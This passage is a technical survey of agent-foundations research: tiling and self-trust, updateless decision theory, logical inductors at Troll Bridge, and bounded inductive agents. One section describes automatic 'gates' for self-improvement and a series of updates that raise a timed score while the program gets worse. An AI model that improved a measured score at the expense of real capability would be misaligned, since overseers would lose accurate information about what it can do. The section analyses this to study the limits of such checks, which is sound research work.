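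Each theory still proves something that the next one doesn't, but from some point on they all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, so by that measure the agents stop losing strength. Other results put conditions on the environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) shows that certain proof-based agents can approve similar successors in worlds with a particular causal structure.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

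Most agents can't wait for a proof that an action will succeed, and have to compare expected utilities. In 2013, Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the obstacle need not apply to such agents. Armstrong did not prove that they tile, meaning that an agent's earlier versions trust its later ones. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) offers some first theorems about tiling, which it describes as mathematical sketches. In that paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity.

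Whether an agent tiles depends on its decision theory. In *counterfactual mugging*, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent using evidential or causal decision theory refuses. Before the flip, such an agent therefore has a reason to replace its later self with one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this conflict because the later self still judges its options by the probabilities it had before the flip.

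Demski and colleagues prove theorems for two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 selects a whole policy, which assigns an action to every possible observation. UDT 1.0 also uses its original probabilities, but it selects an action only for the observation it has made, so it can coordinate poorly with itself. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, without remembering its first choice but knowing which round it is in. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks it will choose green in the other round with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so a UDT 1.0 agent chooses red when q is below 1/3.

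The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes only that a policy's utility depends on its outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, another behaves identically but only pretends to modify the agent. The two policies have the same expected utility, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation selects every action, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust.

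Their main theorem concerns UDT 1.0. Suppose the agent has observed o and is considering a self-modifying action m, which would force it to take action f if it observed o′. Let E(x) be the expected utility of doing x at o, and E(x, y) the expected utility of doing x at o and y at o′. Below, x ranges over actions that don't modify the agent, and m̂ is an action that only looks like m.

1. E(m) = E(m̂, f). This assumes that m changes the response to just one other observation without forcing a further self-modification, and that being forced to do f is worth as much as doing it anyway.
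2. E(m̂, f) ≤ the highest value of E(x, y) for any x and y, by the definition of a maximum.
3. That value ≤ the highest value of E(x, "whatever action belongs to the best pair"). This assumption is called *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
4. The value in line 3 = the highest value of E(x, "whatever action my own rule selects at o′"). This assumes that the agent has no coordination problem like the one with the buttons.
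5. The value in line 4 = the highest value of E(x), because the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, and so learns nothing from being told that it will.

So no self-modification has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action. The agent only needs to know how it will decide at o′, not what it will do there.

The proof-based agent had to establish that its successor is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. In line 3, this agent instead has to expect that whatever its successor selects will be worth at least as much as the best action. Löb's theorem doesn't rule out this expectation, but Demski and colleagues assume it instead of deriving it from how the agent reasons. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is, and they say it almost violates the Vingean principle.

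The proof also puts expectations inside other expectations, so the agent must assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. The paper doesn't construct probabilities that can do this. The theorem rules out only a *strict* preference for self-modification, so the agent might still modify itself in a tie.

UDT has an additional problem for an agent that isn't logically omniscient, because the agent is supposed to rely on its original beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary before it has done much computation. Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those flips, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor instead averages over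 all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Similarly, a non-omniscient agent should learn from the results of its own computations whenever that is advantageous. How to build such an agent is still a matter of conjecture.

### Replacing omniscience with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned draft from 2026, tries to replace the assumption in line 3 with something the agent could learn. If the agent's estimate at that step is off by at most ε, the rest of the argument still works, and self-modification looks better than the best ordinary action by at most ε. The draft considers a *bounded rational inductive agent*, which learns how far to trust different estimates by testing them repeatedly. It argues that this agent's errors and the apparent advantage of self-modification both shrink to zero when averaged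 over many rounds.

The draft's main result removes less than the title suggests. It still assumes that one action at o is best whatever the agent does at o′, and that the choice at o provides no evidence about the choice at o′. To see why the second condition matters, suppose action A at o is worth 0.9 or 0.2, and action B is worth 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the choice at o′. A is better whichever choice the agent makes at o′. But if the agent expects the less favourable choice at o′ if it takes A and the more favourable one if it takes B, it values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The draft proposes to drop the second condition either by accepting less than the best outcome or by making the agent explore, but a troll can exploit exploration.

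Some of the draft's proofs also use conditions that Demski and colleagues only conjectured would help. (A post titled *Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard*, listed on LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, is an earlier sign of the difficulty.) Even if the proofs are correct, an average is weak evidence about any single round, and one early self-modification could be permanent. *Understanding Trust* notes that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent change is, because it never sees all the consequences.

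To be fully reflectively consistent, an agent would have to approve a successor like itself, correctly and for reasons it can establish, without predicting the successor's choices. The existing proofs that proof-based agents can do this cover only restricted goals or environments. For expected-utility maximisers, the best theorem assumes that the agent already expects its later choices to be good. I think Armstrong was right that Löb's theorem need not stop such agents, but nobody has yet shown how one that has to learn mathematics as it goes could justify that expectation.

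### Automatic checks on self-improvement

The agent might not have to trust itself if a separate program decides which changes to accept. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on such programs, which it calls gates. A gate reads the current program and a proposed replacement, and must always finish with a decision to accept or reject. In the paper's simplest example, a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise.

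Suppose the current program scores 0. Someone can write a replacement that runs the gate on the replacement's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. If the gate accepts the replacement, it has accepted a program that is no better, and if it rejects the replacement, it has turned down a real improvement. So no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. They also show that any gate that makes random choices has an error probability above 1/3 in at least one case.

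A gate that accepts only changes proved to be improvements in a sound theory avoids harmful changes, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. The proof-based agent is cautious in a similar way, but for a different reason. Proving that a replacement is better requires proving that the current program scores 0, which can mean proving that it runs forever, and no sound theory proves every truth of this kind.

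A time limit on each test and a limit on the number of proposals remove the impossibility. The gate can test every candidate, and a candidate that tried to run the gate would exceed its own time limit. But the gate then guarantees only a better timed score. Moser and colleagues describe a series of updates that raise this score while making the program worse. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes it solve one task quickly and stop solving another. After five updates, its timed score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

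## A logical inductor with limits on its bets

An agent that has to learn mathematics as it goes needs probabilities for sentences it has neither proved nor refuted. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues treat these probabilities as prices in a market. One proposal for getting an agent to cross the troll's bridge keeps this market but limits how much a trader can bet on a proof. The agent would then cross even if it found a proof that crossing ends badly, so the proposal is an example of loosening, and the most fully worked-out one.

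### How the market works

For every sentence of arithmetic, the market has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls these shares "mathematical truth futures" in *Stuff That's Happened*. If a share costs 50 cents on day n, the reasoner gives its sentence a probability of 1/2 on that day. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences, so the outcomes of more and more bets become known.

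The traders are programs that buy and sell shares at the current prices. The prices form a *logical inductor* if no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. (A program runs in polynomial time if the time it needs on day n is at most some fixed power of n.) For example, suppose the list already rules out a certain program outputting both 0 and 1, but shares in "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" cost 60 cents each. A trader that sells one share of each collects $1.20 and later pays out at most $1. A logical inductor can make a mistake like this once, but it can't repeat the mistake forever in a pattern that a polynomial-time trader could detect.

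This gives sentences reasonable prices before they are proved or disproved. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents long before the theorem prover reaches that digit. A logical inductor is therefore not logically omniscient, though in the limit its prices are consistent and every theorem costs $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes such prices, though it doesn't make decisions. It simulates a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, and every day it searches for prices at which their purchases and sales nearly cancel out. They describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it is very slow and its guarantees apply mostly in the long run.

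### An agent that crosses for years and then stops

*Logical inductor decision theory* (LIDT) uses a logical inductor's prices to choose actions. The agent's action in round n is the output of a known program, so the inductor can price the sentences "the agent crosses in round n" and "the agent crosses in round n and gets 1". Dividing the second price by the first gives the probability of success conditional on crossing. The agent takes the action with the highest conditional expected utility, except in a small fraction of rounds when it explores at random.

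Suppose a safe crossing pays 1, an explosion pays 0 and staying pays 0.5, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses while exploring. The agent should cross whenever it gives success a probability above 1/2. According to *Troll Bridge*, this agent may cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and never cross deliberately again. Unlike agents that are convinced from the start that the bridge will explode, it would be giving up an action that had worked in almost every round.

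Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sketches a proof for a more elaborate agent and credits most of the ideas to Eisenstat. To apply the proof to the simpler agent, let Cₙ be "the agent crosses in round n" and let Xₙ be "if it crosses in round n, the bridge explodes".

1. Assume that a proof of Xₙ is on the list by day n, and that Cₙ is true.
2. If n is large enough, the prices nearly agree with what is on the list, so the agent expected less from crossing than from staying.
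3. The agent must therefore have crossed because it was exploring.
4. The troll blew up the bridge, so Xₙ is true.
5. For all large n, if Xₙ has a proof by day n, then Xₙ is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, Xₙ is true for all large n.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he did not believe the argument, though he had not thought about it carefully. He warned that both "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem needed great care. As a test, he proposed a market in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth really wants to cross, and asked what happens when that trader tries. Demski answered that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, the proof eliminates this trader. He expected the same result for a market that only comes to believe proofs quickly, but agreed that the difference might block the argument. He had not checked the sketch in detail.

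### A proof as a licence to bet without limit

*Passing Troll Bridge*, a 2018 forum post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, takes up Christiano's test. Diffractor agrees with Demski that an agent using the market whose prices jump to $1 probably ends up refusing to cross. This market respects logic in the strict sense, so step 2 of the sketch holds no matter how wealthy the traders who favour crossing are.

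The ordinary logical inductor's budget rule has nearly the same effect as an explicit rule that makes prices jump. A trader with a budget of b dollars may not make a bet that could lose more than b in any situation that the list still leaves open. Once a sentence φ is on the list, φ is true in all of those situations, so buying φ for less than $1 cannot lose money, and the rule permits a purchase of any size. A poor trader can wait for the proof of φ to appear, then buy as many shares as the largest number it can write down. Its order outweighs those of everyone who bets against φ, and the price goes to $1.

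At the bridge, a proof of Xₙ makes "the agent crosses in round n and gets 1" false in every situation not yet ruled out. Any trader can then sell unlimited shares of that sentence without risk, so Christiano's rich trader loses control of the price and the agent does not cross. The loophole thus links the existence of a proof to the agent's behaviour, as the sketch requires. Diffractor also suspects that someone who could choose the order in which proofs appear might be able to make any logical inductor take either bill in the five-and-ten problem.

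### Capping the size of a trade

Diffractor's modified rule limits the number of shares a trader can trade in a day. The limit is the trader's budget plus the lowest possible value of its past trades. It applies to every sentence, including those already on the list.

Suppose a trader has a budget of $10, has not traded before, and sees a proved sentence selling for 60 cents. The standard rule would let it order a million shares, but the modified rule lets it buy only 10, for a guaranteed profit of $4. If the price has not moved, it can buy 14 the next day. Traders who follow the proof still grow richer, and those who bet against it grow poorer, but the price now takes time to rise toward $1.

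The cap makes it possible to build a trader that keeps the agent crossing. This trader, the *enforcer*, starts with a budget of X dollars and buys only shares that pay $1 if the agent crosses and succeeds, with the bet called off if the agent stays. It does nothing until the market values staying at less than 0.505, which eventually happens. After that, it starts buying whenever the price falls below 51 cents, and commits its whole budget by the time the price reaches 50.5 cents. Unless another trader can outspend it, the price stays above 50.5 cents, so the agent values crossing at more than 0.505 and crosses in every round in which it isn't exploring.

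To push the price down, someone has to sell at least as many shares as the enforcer can buy. Diffractor treats all the other traders as a single opponent and shows that this opponent can move at most 7 shares at the start. This limit rises only as the enforcer loses money. But selling to the enforcer is a bad bet, because the opponent gets at most 51 cents for a share that nearly always pays $1. If the agent explores in 1% of rounds and crosses in half of those, the enforcer gains 49 cents in 99% of rounds and loses 51 cents in 0.5%, so it earns about 48 cents a share on average.

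The Löbian argument then fails at step 2. If a proof of Xₙ appeared, traders who noticed it would sell as many shares as the cap allowed, and the enforcer would buy them all. The price would stay above 50.5 cents, so the agent would cross for the expected gain and the bridge would hold. A proof of Xₙ would therefore not make Xₙ true, so the premise that Löb's theorem requires is missing. Diffractor explained to a puzzled reader that the agent would disbelieve a proof that the bridge explodes, which is why no such proof turns up.

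The chicken rule works similarly, since a consistent agent never has to carry out its threat to defy a proof. But the cap has a bigger drawback, because it also slows the market's response to proofs that are found.

### What Diffractor leaves unproved

The opponent might still win enough to outspend the enforcer if the agent happened to explore its way onto the bridge many times in quick succession. Diffractor relies on a conjecture related to the *gambler's ruin* theorems, which show that a gambler who keeps making unfavourable bets eventually goes broke. The conjecture is that such a gambler, facing a player who starts out sufficiently richer, very probably never becomes as rich as that player. Diffractor is "extremely confident" that this is true but does not prove it. If it is true, then for any probability below 1, some starting budget X keeps the agent crossing forever with at least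 that probability.

The argument also assumes that the theorem prover isn't much slower to prove safe crossings than explosions. The enforcer gets its winnings only when a proof of the round's outcome reaches the list. If proofs of explosions arrived promptly but proofs of safe crossings arrived very rarely, the enforcer would pay for its losses at once and wait indefinitely for its gains. An agent that observes the result directly after each round avoids this problem.

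The modified market is not strictly a logical inductor. A polynomial-time trader exempt from the cap could make very rapidly growing bets on proved sentences and profit without limit from the gap between the list and the prices. Yet Diffractor says that every theorem in *Logical Induction* can also be proved for the modified market. Each original proof describes a trader that would profit if the theorem were false, and nearly all of these traders already keep their bets within their minimum wealth plus a constant. Diffractor adjusts the rest. The post only outlines the new proofs.

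Diffractor calls the construction "horribly hacky" and expects the true solution not to use exploration. The designer has to know in advance which action needs an enforcer and roughly when to activate it. The cap alone also doesn't make the agent cross. If the richest trader at the start were a pessimist who sold shares in success, the agent would cross only when exploring. Every crossing would then end in an explosion, and the pessimist would make money. With the cap, whether the agent refuses to cross depends on the initial distribution of wealth, whereas without it the agent refuses whatever its starting beliefs. This is progress by Demski's test for a genuine Troll Bridge problem, because an agent that merely starts with the wrong beliefs isn't reasoning badly.

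### The free-money objection

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* acknowledges that looseness of this kind can block the proof but calls it "worryingly unprincipled". If a proved sentence costs 60 cents, anyone who buys it is certain to make 40 cents. A market that allows larger bets closes such gaps sooner, so larger bets are an improvement by the standard that justified logical induction. The cap is a "dead-weight loss", since it makes the beliefs slightly worse and no rule of good belief recommends it, but without it, the agent doesn't cross the bridge.

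Diffractor's claim about the theorems suggests that the loss is small, which Demski already accepts. The objection is that the designer makes the logic stricter everywhere else and relaxes it only where a proof would do harm.

The traders' money also serves only to score beliefs, because the traders are parts of the agent's own calculation and nobody withdraws their winnings. The agent's real payoffs come from the bridge. With exploration in 1% of rounds, an agent that otherwise crosses averages 0.9925 a round, and one that otherwise stays averages 0.4975. The reason to leave the gap open therefore comes from decision theory and applies to this bridge, not to proofs in general.

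The same looseness would hurt in other problems. Diffractor imagines a trader that bets that taking the $10 in the five-and-ten problem means getting mauled by wolves. Under the standard budget rule, a proof that the $10 pays $10 stops this trader at once. Under the cap, the trader could keep making these bets for a long time if it were rich enough. Its bets are called off whenever the agent takes the $5, so it loses money only in the rare rounds when exploration makes the agent take the $10. The cap limits bets on useful and harmful proofs equally, so a principled way of loosening the budget rule would need to distinguish between them.

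### Letting an early belief state choose the policy

The agent might make this distinction itself by deciding, before it finds a proof, how much the proof should affect its actions. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes an agent that consults its market twice. For the decision in round n, it first takes the prices from a much earlier day f(n), such as log n. It uses them to choose a policy, which is a program that takes the prices on day n as input and returns an action:

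policy = the p with the highest E_f(n)[U | the agent adopts p], action = p(prices on day n).

The early prices can select a policy that acts on the later ones, ignores them, or uses them only for certain questions. (The agent also explores by sometimes picking a policy at random, and the set of policies it considers grows slowly with n.)

Counterfactual mugging shows why an agent might want to ignore a proof when it chooses. Suppose the parity of a distant digit of π replaces the coin, and the predictor asks for the $10 if the digit is even. On day f(n) the market has not computed the digit and prices each parity at 50 cents, so a policy of paying is worth $45, as it was before the flip in the original version. By day n the market may have a proof that the digit is even, and the agent pays anyway. It fully believes the proof but does not base its choice on it. This is also loosening, and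 here the agent could have stated its reason beforehand.

The same method handles *Agent Simulates Predictor*. In this problem, a predictor puts a prize in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave a smaller, visible sum. The predictor runs the market only to day g(n), so by day n the agent can work out exactly what the predictor did. If the agent decides then, taking both always looks better, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty. But if f(n) is much smaller than g(n), the agent chooses its policy before it can work out the prediction. The predictor can work out that choice, so the best policy is to take only the closed box, which then contains the prize.

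Nevertheless, Demski is fairly sure that this agent fails at the bridge. The sketch above applies with day f(n) in place of day n. As long as f keeps growing, the early prices eventually reflect the proof that crossing leads to an explosion, and a policy of crossing then looks bad. A slow f delays this enormously. If f(n) is log₂ n and the market needs 1,000 days to find the proof, the early prices don't reflect it until round 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But a slow f also delays everything else the agent has to learn about which policies work. If f stopped growing before it reached the day the market finds the proof, the agent would never use the proof, but it would rely forever on the prices from one early day.

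Demski calls policy selection "a dirty trick" because it includes no rule for choosing f. If f grows too slowly, the early prices are still chaotic when the agent picks a policy. If it grows too fast, they already reflect the facts that the agent would have done better to ignore. In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested using the prices on day f(f(n)) to choose how to use those on day f(n). Demski preferred to look at human intuitions about what to ignore. An agent that ignores too much might give up control to beings we don't think exist, and one that ignores too little might lose chances to cooperate. Martín Soto, who has also worked on such agents, replied to Ngo that further levels give more protection from harmful knowledge but base the first choice on sillier beliefs. He considers the general problem unsolvable, because only an agent that had already thought about all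 the information could know which parts to ignore.

### A prior that doesn't learn

An agent is *logically updateless* if it chooses its policy using beliefs that the results of later computations do not change. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* explains why one might want this and why it is hard to achieve. Before the agent computes the digit of π, it weighs what would happen if the digit were odd against what would happen if it were even. Afterward, it no longer cares about the case it has ruled out. Its earlier and later versions therefore have different goals in effect, and they conflict as they did over the coin. UDT resolves the conflict over the coin with a fixed prior. The agent has no such prior for mathematics, because working out what a prior implies is itself a computation, and the results change the agent's beliefs.

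Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a *thin* prior. Further computation would have to make it more precise without adding new logical facts. It would also have to predict what different policies lead to, and take account of computations when the agent explicitly gives it their results. Facts built in from the start would do no harm, since only learning new ones puts the earlier and later agents in conflict.

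A logical inductor is not thin. Early on, it gives a distant binary digit of π a probability of about 1/2. Later the probability is close to 0 or 1, because some traders have computed the digit themselves, without being given the answer. It is then too late to use the market to find out what probabilities it would have assigned if the digit had been different.

An early market state that the agent saves and never updates would be what Benson-Tilsen calls a *small* prior. An agent that always deferred to it would be only trivially stable, and an observer could say little more about the agent than that it does whatever looked best when the state was saved. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* raises a similar doubt about its own agent. A policy would probably have no reason to replace itself with an equally fast one, since it could work out what the other policy would do and do that. But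 the agent would be committed to its first choice of policy, whereas ideally an agent could keep thinking about which policy to use and still approve of itself.

### Deciding to stop thinking

The reader of *Troll Bridge* who wanted the agent to stop thinking before it reached the harmful proof suggested giving it a special action, "stop thinking about this", which it would regularly consider taking.

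The special action doesn't answer Demski's objection that the agent would have to stop too early, and it has other problems. An agent using ordinary evidential decision theory can't stop partway, because it has to finish calculating its expectations before it can choose anything. The proposal therefore needs an agent whose beliefs improve as it thinks longer, such as a logical inductor. If that agent wrongly decides that a line of thought is dangerous, it never pursues it and so never discovers the mistake. Demski considers this a partial form of logical updatelessness, and it leaves the agent with the same problem as choosing f.

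The reader's second idea was to let the agent think freely and restore an earlier set of beliefs whenever it ran into a harmful proof. If it restored them exactly, it would repeat the same reasoning, so it would have to change something, such as marking the path it had taken as forbidden. Demski objected that the agent might use the mark to work out what it was supposed to have forgotten. Even a restoration that leaves no trace can come too late. Suppose that a predictor rewards one particular action and punishes every other, but only if the agent at some point realises this. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought no longer knows how to get the reward, and the predictor still punishes it.

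## Agents that test promises instead of proving consequences

An agent can also choose without working out what its actions imply. It can run many programs that each recommend an action and predict the reward, test their advice, and keep following the ones whose predictions hold up. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of rational choice for such agents, called *boundedly rational inductive agents* (BRIAs). The theory doesn't assume that the agent knows every logical truth, and it has no rule about what the agent should do with a proof. The draft on tiling without omniscience relies on agents of this kind.

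### An offer that no omniscient agent can answer

Oesterheld and colleagues have two objections to logical omniscience. One is Lipman's familiar objection that standard decision theory assumes the agent already knows the answers to hard computations. If one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π and the other pays 0.6, the theory can only recommend computing the digit, but someone who can't predict it should take the 0.6.

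Their other complaint is that omniscience can lead to a contradiction. In the *Simplified Adversarial Offer*, an agent chooses between two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀. Otherwise it pays 0.

Suppose the agent is deterministic and logically omniscient, so it knows what its own program will choose, and suppose it always takes the option it knows to be worth more. If the program chooses a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so the agent takes a₁. If the program chooses a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so the agent takes a₀. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists. In the five-and-ten problem, conditioning on the action the agent was certain not to take left that action without a value. Here the rules give the untaken option a definite value, and an agent that knew this value would always switch.

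In practice, an agent that takes a₁ gets 0 every time, because a₁ is worth 1 only if the agent doesn't take it. An agent that keeps track of its rewards would soon settle on a₀. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore base their theory only on rewards the agent receives, and don't assign a reward to options it didn't take.

This separates their theory from most work on repeated choice, where researchers often judge an agent by its *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what some fixed strategy would have earned. Suppose an agent takes a₁ in a fraction p of the rounds, so that it earns (1 − p)/2 a round. Always taking a₀ would have earned 1/2. Always taking a₁ would supposedly have earned 1 − p, since a₁ was worth 1 whenever the agent declined it. Whatever p is, the agent earns at least 1/4 a round less than the better of these strategies. The gap is smallest when p = 1/2, but the agent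 then earns only 1/4 a round, half of what it would get by always taking a₀. An agent could eliminate the regret by choosing at random in a way that doesn't affect the payoffs, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it odd to make rationality depend on a source of randomness.

### Promises, tests and records

A BRIA faces an endless sequence of decision problems with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round t it picks an option and gives an *estimate* of the reward it will receive. A *hypothesis* is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The designer decides which hypotheses the agent has to consider, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

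The agent must first avoid *overestimating* its rewards in the long run. If rₜ is the reward in round t, then

(1/T) · Σ (estimateₜ − rₜ), summed over the first T rounds,

must end up at or below 0 as T grows, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing. This requirement does not rule out bad choices. An agent could take a₁ forever, estimate 0 and never be wrong.

The second requirement, *coverage*, concerns the hypotheses that the agent rejects. The agent *rejects* a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. It *tests* a hypothesis by taking the option that the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's *record* is the sum, over all its tests, of the reward received minus the reward promised. An agent may reject a hypothesis a finite number of times whatever its record. If it rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the record must fall without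 limit over those rounds, so the agent must keep testing the hypothesis.

Together, the requirements lead the agent to take a₀ in nearly every round of the Adversarial Offer, without having to estimate what a₁ would have paid. One hypothesis always recommends a₀ and promises 1/2. Since a₀ pays exactly 1/2, this hypothesis's record stays at 0 however often the agent tests it. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimates are at least 1/2. To avoid overestimating, the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average, which it can do only by taking a₀ in nearly every round.

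### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, and it bids the reward it promises or all its wealth, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity over time, while the total allowance paid to all hypotheses per round must average out to zero.

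Suppose there are only two hypotheses for the Adversarial Offer. The *steady* hypothesis recommends a₀ and promises 0.5, and the *tempting* hypothesis recommends a₁ and promises 1. Each starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.4/n after round n.

| Round | Steady bid | Tempting bid | Option taken | Reward | Tempting wealth afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | a₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
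| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | a₁ | 0 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.133 | a₀ | 0.5 | 0.233 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.532 | a₁ | 0 | 0.04 |

In round 1 the tempting hypothesis stakes all its wealth on a reward of 1 and gets nothing. It can then win only after its allowances have built up to more than 0.5. The steady hypothesis wins rounds 4 to 9, paying 0.5 and getting 0.5 back each time. After round 10, the tempting hypothesis next wins in rounds 34 and 118, and each gap is about 3.5 times as long as the last. By round 118 the agent has tested the tempting hypothesis five times, leaving it with a record of −5, and has earned an average of 0.479 a round. The agent's total overestimate is about 3.14, or 0.027 a round. The total can never exceed the wealth and allowances that the hypotheses have received, so the average overestimate shrinks to zero.

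The full construction adds new hypotheses over time and gives later ones smaller allowances. The agent needs slightly more computing time than any of its hypotheses. Otherwise, one of them could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis and could never test it. Self-reference therefore limits which hypotheses the agent can cover, but it no longer produces a contradiction.

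### What these agents learn

If some option is guaranteed to pay at least a certain amount in each round, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, a BRIA earns at least that much on average. So a swindler can't keep taking money from a BRIA that could always walk away with a sure gain. The same result implies that a BRIA learns to take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills that box only for agents that leave a second, visible sum behind. Taking only the closed box yields the reward promised by the hypothesis that recommends it.

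The theory also covers bets on π. Suppose that in round t the agent can take either the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π or a fixed sum, which alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly that amount, so it never fails. Another always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, they average 0.5 over its tests, so this hypothesis's record rises by about 0.01 per test. The record would also rise, though more slowly, if the promise were closer to 0.5. The agent's estimates must therefore approach 0.5 in rounds where the fixed sum is 0.4 and 0.6 in the others. To earn the resulting average of 0.55, the agent has to take the digit when the fixed sum is 0.4 and the fixed sum when it is 0.6. This assumes that fast programs can't predict distant digits of π, which seems likely but nobody has proved.

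The theory allows a wide range of outcomes in games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone. (Dividing by 3 brings these payoffs into the required range.) A player that defects is sure of at least 1. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1 on average, including constant cooperation.

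In their construction, the players nearly always cooperate. Occasionally, one defects to test hypotheses that promise more, and the other defects in the same round, so a hypothesis that promised 3 for defecting gets 1 and fails its test. When one player tests cooperation, the other defects and gets 3. The defector isn't testing any hypothesis in that round, so the 3 doesn't improve the record of a hypothesis that recommends defecting. The construction works equally well for patterns that earn barely more than 1, so the theory permits cooperation but doesn't require it.

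All these guarantees concern the long run. A BRIA doesn't have to bet sensibly on π in its first thousand rounds, and the theory doesn't help with a single bet on an unsolved conjecture. The theory also covers only the reward in the current round and ignores how the choice affects later ones. Because the agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, it will repeatedly try terrible options if some program recommends them. *Musings on Exploration* raised the same objection to random exploration.

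### The learner at the bridge

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for crossing safely, 0 if the bridge explodes and 0.5 for staying off it. If the troll blows up the bridge only when PA is inconsistent, crossing always gives a reward of 1. The hypothesis "cross, and expect 1" never fails, so a BRIA that covers it learns to cross in nearly every round. The Löbian argument fails here because it needs a step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent doesn't expect to gain by crossing", and a proof doesn't by itself change this agent's estimates.

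The troll could instead punish the agent's tests, just as it could punish exploration by a learner that relies only on past rewards. *Troll Bridge* gives the example of a typical reinforcement learner, which has no chicken rule for the troll to punish but still has to explore. Whether the learner ends up crossing depends on how optimistic it is at the start.

The same is true of a BRIA. Suppose the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to test a hypothesis that it currently rejects. One BRIA crosses in every round, estimates 1 and gets 1. No hypothesis can promise more, so it has nothing to test. Another estimates about 0.5 and stays off the bridge except in rare test rounds, when it crosses and the bridge always explodes. This requires that no hypothesis can predict which rounds are tests. Both agents meet the two requirements. The second resembles the cooperators in the Prisoner's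 Dilemma, whose tests of defection always fail. Since the outcome depends on where the agent starts, this version isn't a genuine Troll Bridge problem by Demski's tests. So a BRIA does cross the original bridge, but without facing the difficulty that the problem was meant to expose.

### Whether a learner needs to respect logic

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski goes further and asks for an agent that crosses while still giving probability 1 to whatever it has proved. This requirement led to an exchange with Vanessa Kosoy, who developed *infra-Bayesianism* with Alex Appel. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), this framework modifies Bayesian decision theory for environments that are too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe exactly, or that can simulate what the agent will do. Its hypotheses can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open.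 Demski had noted that infra-Bayesian agents don't respect logic, and that it was unclear how to make them do so.

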